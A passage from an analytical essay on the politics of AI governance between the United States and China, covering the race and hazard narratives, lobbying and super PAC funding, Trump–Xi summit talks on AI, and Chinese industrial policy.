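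American politicians from both parties describe AI as a competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing that May at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the senators for sensible regulation that wouldn't slow his company down. President Biden had combined the hazard and competition framings in his farewell address that January, when he warned of new threats from AI without safeguards and insisted that America, not China, had to lead.

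Legislators have reasons to side with these companies even if most voters want stricter rules. Few people choose a candidate because of AI policy, but a well-funded campaign can end a legislator's career. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). According to Transformer, the PAC raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI.

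People gain from the hazard narrative too. It brings grants to safety researchers, customers to companies that test models, and more influence to officials who regulate them. Large developers may prefer strict rules if smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. Scale AI could profit from either narrative, since it now also develops safety tests with the US government.

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on catastrophic risks. That connection, which Transformer discloses, is relevant to its criticism of the race narrative. The foundation also funded think tanks whose ideas influenced the Biden administration, and a programme that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Some of the officials who worried most about powerful AI then helped to design the chip controls against China. Because they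 feared the technology, they wanted to keep it from China as well as make it safe, so persuading officials that AI is dangerous won't necessarily make them want to share anything with Beijing.

### What Trump and Xi can afford to say

Pew quotes Trump as saying that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". In November 2026, shortly before his second summit of the year in China, in Shenzhen, he rejected any globalist regulation of AI. The day after the summit, he promised joint guardrails that he and Xi would make themselves. These statements are more politically compatible than they seem, because Trump's supporters dislike international bodies that could tell American companies what to do, but a personal agreement with Xi lets him take credit as a dealmaker.

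Trump also has an advantage over politicians who have called for cooperation more consistently. In spring 2026 Bernie Sanders, one of the most left-wing senators, appeared with two Chinese scientists at a Capitol Hill event and called for countries to work together on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Weeks later, at the Beijing summit in May, Trump agreed with Xi to hold official talks on AI. Richard Nixon benefited from the same double standard when he visited China in 1972, because few Americans could believe he was soft on communism.

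This makes American support for the talks fragile, because Republican voters who trust Trump to deal with Xi may not trust the next president to do so. Public opinion alone probably won't keep the talks going. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and self-regulation by companies, matches public preferences less well than Chinese or European policy does, even when they look only at American respondents. If American leaders can ignore the public's preference for safety rules at home, they can probably ignore its views on an agreement with China.

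Xi doesn't have to win elections, but he needs economic growth and the cooperation of officials and companies. Chinese leaders have promoted AI and safety together for some time. At a party meeting in July 2024, they named AI as one of eight technologies essential to modernising the country and called for new systems to oversee AI safety. But Corvino and Li found that, as of 2024, Beijing had made no major state investment in AI safety research.

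Chinese industrial policy doesn't obviously conflict with Xi's calls to keep AI under human control. The government's AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through ordinary industries, partly to cope with an ageing population, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. Officials at the national planning agency have compared AI to electricity and the steam engine. Beijing can easily promise not to lose control of a superintelligence because it isn't publicly trying to build one.

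For the same reason, Xi's promise is weak evidence that he would accept a costly safety measure. Chinese planners want companies to adopt AI quickly, and a long safety test before each release would delay that. The views of the Tsinghua and Peking students suggest that he wouldn't face much public pressure to slow down. Most supported government regulation of AI, but few were afraid of it.
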